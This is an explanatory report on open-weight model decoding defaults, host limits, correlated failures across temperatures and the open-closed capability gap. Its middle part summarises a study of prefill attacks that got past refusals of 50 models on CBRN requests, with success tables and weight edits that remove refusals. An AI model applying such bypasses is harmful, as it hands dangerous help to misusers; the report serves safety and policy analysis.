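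Developers often publish their recommended settings in a text file called generation_config.json, stored beside the weights. For Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, the file sets the temperature to 0.6 and top-p to 0.9, according to Together AI's *Where can I locate the default parameter values for a specific model?* (2025), a help page from a company that hosts open-weight models. vLLM applies the file by default if it finds one. Modular, which makes similar software, documents that the user's value takes priority over the developer's file, which takes priority over the software's own default. Anyone can therefore override the developer's choice by including one number in a request or by editing the file.

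Users can also get every log-probability. OpenAI returns at most 20 alternatives per position, but software that runs the weights computes a score for every token in the vocabulary and can keep them all. It can also score text that the user wrote. Prefilling needs no special option, because the user adds words to the text before the model computes the next token.

This access also helps safety researchers, for example when they use importance sampling to estimate how often rare harms occur. A downloaded model stays the same until its owner changes it, so the owner doesn't have to watch for unannounced updates.

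### Renting open weights from a host

Large models need expensive servers, so people often pay a company to run open weights for them. That company can impose limits that the weights don't have. Moonshot AI's own API for Kimi K2.6 fixes the temperature at 1.0 with thinking on and 0.6 with thinking off, and returns an error for any other value. For people who download and run the weights, Moonshot's *Kimi K2.6* merely recommends the same two temperatures and a top-p of 0.95.

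Hosts of the same model can set different rules. Moonshot accepts only a temperature of 1.0 for Kimi K3, while NVIDIA's *Request response from the model* lists a temperature range of 0 to 1 and a fixed top-p. Tencent Cloud lists a fixed temperature of 1.0 and a fixed top-p of 0.95 for Kimi models. On its own API, DeepSeek sets the top-p for V4 Pro in thinking mode to 0.95 if the model can call tools and 1.0 otherwise. Customers who dislike one host's limits can look for another host or run the weights themselves on a rented server.

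A setting that the customer leaves out may also differ between hosts. If a customer sets no temperature, OpenRouter sends none and each host applies its own default, so two identical requests could run at different temperatures.

### Prefilling on 50 open-weight models

In February 2026, three researchers at FAR.AI, a nonprofit, published *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, the largest study of such attacks up to then. They tested 50 models from six developers on 179 clearly harmful requests, mainly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Unless otherwise stated, the models ran at their default decoding settings.

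The researchers tried 23 prefilling strategies, with five versions of each. A strategy succeeded on a request if at least one of its five answers gave strong, practical help, and two judge models had to agree on that answer. For comparison, they sent each request 115 times without a prefill, divided the answers into 23 groups of five and used the group with the highest success rate. The table shows the share of requests that produced a harmful answer.

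| Model | No prefill, best group of five | Best single strategy | No prefill, all 115 answers | All 23 strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | 53.6% | 96.1% | 83.2% | 99.4% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 7.8% | 91.6% | 8.9% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 14.5% | 90.5% | 29.6% | 100% |
| Qwen3-Next Instruct | 5.6% | 87.2% | 7.3% | 97.2% |
| GLM-4.7 | 15.6% | 73.7% | 16.2% | 96.1% |
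| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 0.6% | 32.4% | 0.6% | 75.4% |

For most of these models, repeating the plain request raised the share of requests that got a harmful answer much less than prefilling did. Going from five tries to 115 raised it by about one percentage point for Kimi-K2-Thinking, while a prefill raised it by more than 80. This supports the case for blocking prefilling on hosted models with strong refusals, though a block achieves less where refusals are weak. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 93% of the requests within 115 plain tries, and prefilling raised that only to 98%.

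Qwen3-Next Thinking was the most robust of the six, but its result depends heavily on the scoring. The best strategy's success rate was 32% when both judges had to find the same answer harmful, but at least 88% under either judge alone. Prefills written specifically for this model raised the 32% rate to 55%.

Thinking made gpt-oss-120b more resistant to prefilling. The table shows its results when it answered without its usual thinking. When the researchers placed the prefill in the thinking instead, the best strategy succeeded on only 17% of requests.

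Larger models were generally no more robust. With all strategies available, the success rate was 98% for the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 models and 97% for the 405-billion-parameter model. In the Qwen3-2507 Thinking family, the success rate rose with size, from 70% at 4 billion parameters to 84% at 235 billion.

Several reasoning models wrote the harmful material in their thinking and then refused in the final answer. A hosted service that hides the thinking would show only the refusal, but someone who runs the model themselves can read both.

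The study doesn't show how useful the answers would be in practice. The requests needed general information and little reasoning, and the researchers didn't check whether the answers were correct. Skipping the thinking also lowered gpt-oss-120b's score on a maths benchmark by 10 to 54 percentage points under almost all the strategies, so the model might give poorer help with technically difficult requests.

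Even perfect resistance to prefills wouldn't secure an open-weight model, because users can retrain the weights or edit them to remove refusals. The researchers also tested edited versions that others had published. Without a prefill, and with five tries per request, the edited Qwen3-Next Thinking gave harmful answers to 78% of requests, the edited Qwen3-Next Instruct to 92% and the edited gpt-oss-120b to 98%.

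### When users choose different temperatures

If users choose their own settings, their copies of a model might be less likely to fail together. The invented example in which 1% of situations are misleading can test this. Suppose a third of users run the model at temperature 0, a third at 1 and a third at 2. A randomly chosen copy's harm rate in each kind of situation is the average of the rates at the three temperatures, which is 3.4% in ordinary situations and 72% in misleading ones. The correlation formula applies as before.

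| Users' temperatures | Mean harm rate | Two copies both fail | Correlation | Failures among 1,000 copies in a misleading situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone at 1 | 1.6% | 0.4% | 0.22 | 600 |
| A third each at 0, 1 and 2 | 4.1% | 0.6% | 0.12 | 717 |
| A third at 0, the rest at 1 | 1.4% | 0.5% | 0.38 | 733 |
| 90% at 1, 5% each at 0 and 2 | 2.0% | 0.4% | 0.19 | 618 |

Splitting users evenly between the three temperatures nearly halves the correlation between failures but raises the mean harm rate from 1.6% to 4.1%. Almost four-fifths of the failures come from the users at a temperature of 2.

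Large joint failures can grow even as the correlation falls. In a misleading situation, the even split produces 717 failures among 1,000 copies, compared with 600 when every copy runs at temperature 1, because the copies at temperature 0 all fail. If it took 650 badly timed electric cars to overload the local grid, the mixture would almost certainly overload it, while a uniform temperature of 1 almost certainly wouldn't. The correlation falls because the high-temperature copies add many scattered failures in ordinary situations.

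Variety does not always lower the correlation, because whether users go above or below the default matters as much as how many users change it. If a third of users choose 0 and nobody goes above 1, the correlation rises to 0.38, while the mean harm rate falls slightly.

### What users choose in practice

In the last row of the table, most users keep the default temperature of 1, and the results are close to those for a uniform temperature. How realistic that assumption is depends on how often people change the settings.

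*How Developers Configure LLM Inference* (2026) studied which options developers set in code repositories. About 80% of the available options appeared in at most 10% of repositories, but decoding settings were among the exceptions. For vLLM, 32.9% of the recorded temperatures were exactly 0. Top-p was also commonly set to 1, which turns that filter off.

These figures suggest that many developers override the published temperature, but that their choices cluster. They don't show how many people keep the defaults, because the study could count only settings that were written down. It also counted repositories, so a student's test script counts as much as a product with a million users. The third row of the table uses the one-third share at temperature 0, but its assumption that everyone else runs at 1 is only illustrative.

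Professional advice may encourage developers to choose similarly low temperatures. *Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells* (2025) treats an unset temperature as a coding flaw because defaults differ between models and can change without warning. It recommends 0 to 0.3 for precise, repeatable automation and 0.7 to 1.0 for creative writing. This is sensible for an individual program, but if many developers of automated agents follow it, they will run copies of a model at the settings at which the copies behave most alike.

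People who do keep the defaults may have the same settings across many companies, since Together AI and vLLM both take them from the developer's file. A poorly chosen value in that file could affect otherwise unconnected users. The developer can publish a correction, but people who have already downloaded the file won't get it unless they update their copies.

### What developers can still do

The only safeguards that come with a model's weights are those trained into them. Qi and colleagues' recovery training, for example, also made a model much more resistant to attacks that vary the decoding settings. In contrast, the greedy draft that Howard and colleagues use to preserve refusals is part of the decoder, so anyone who runs the weights can leave it out.

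Lin and colleagues showed, by comparing top-p with top-k, that testing at one setting isn't enough to check such training. A developer releasing open weights needs to measure at least the harm rate at the published defaults, which is relevant to accidents, and the highest rate at any setting a user might choose, which is relevant to misuse. The FAR.AI study's prefilling test took about 20,600 answers per model, which a company that can train a model can afford.

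Such tests matter more for open-weight models because the developer can't withdraw the model. If a hosted provider finds that a temperature of 2 weakens refusals, it can block that value for every customer. The developer of an open-weight model can only release a better version and hope that people switch.

Defaults can still reduce accidents. In the invented example, Llama 3.3's default temperature of 0.6 and top-p of 0.9 would remove the harmful option from ordinary situations and give it a probability of 66% in misleading ones. Compared with unfiltered sampling at a temperature of 1, the mean harm rate would fall from 1.6% to 0.7%, but the correlation would triple to 0.66. A developer choosing defaults therefore faces the same trade-off as a hosted provider. These defaults help users who want harmless answers, but they don't stop anyone who changes them.

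Results also vary between developers. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. CAISI found that the model's safeguards allowed it to help develop cyber exploits and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the US models it was compared with. But GLM-5.2 appeared more resistant to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training) than other Chinese open-weight models CAISI had evaluated.

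### How far open models trail hosted ones

Someone looking for harmful help can choose between a more capable hosted model with restrictions and a less capable open-weight model without them. API restrictions therefore prevent more misuse when the capability gap is large. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. On its index of general ability, the gap was about as large as that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

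The gap depends on the task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page puts it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had estimated four to seven months that summer, down from six to ten for earlier open-weight models. AISI found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on narrow cyber tasks, but only as well as the older Opus 4.5 on longer ones.

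Public benchmarks may understate the gap between open and closed models. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on those with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private ones. One possible reason is that public questions appear in training data.

If these estimates also apply to dangerous abilities, blocking prefilling on a hosted model keeps some kinds of help from people who would misuse it for roughly four to ten months. This delay can be valuable in cybersecurity, where defenders could use the time to find and fix flaws. Misusers who can't afford a server may have to wait longer. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match frontier performance within a year.

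The delay applies only to tasks that no open-weight model can do yet. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for six Firefox releases into working exploits before users received the updates, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release. Restricting prefilling on a stronger hosted model does little to prevent a task like this, because a misuser can use GLM-5.3 instead. Restrictions on each new hosted model again delay misuse of whatever it alone can do, but anyone who kept a copy of an open-weight model can still use that model's abilities.

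The capability gap between hosted and open-weight models matters much less for accidents than for deliberate misuse. A hospital that uses a hosted assistant has no reason to switch models to evade the provider's controls, so its risk of getting a wrong dose from the assistant depends on the settings the provider fixes, however capable open-weight models become.
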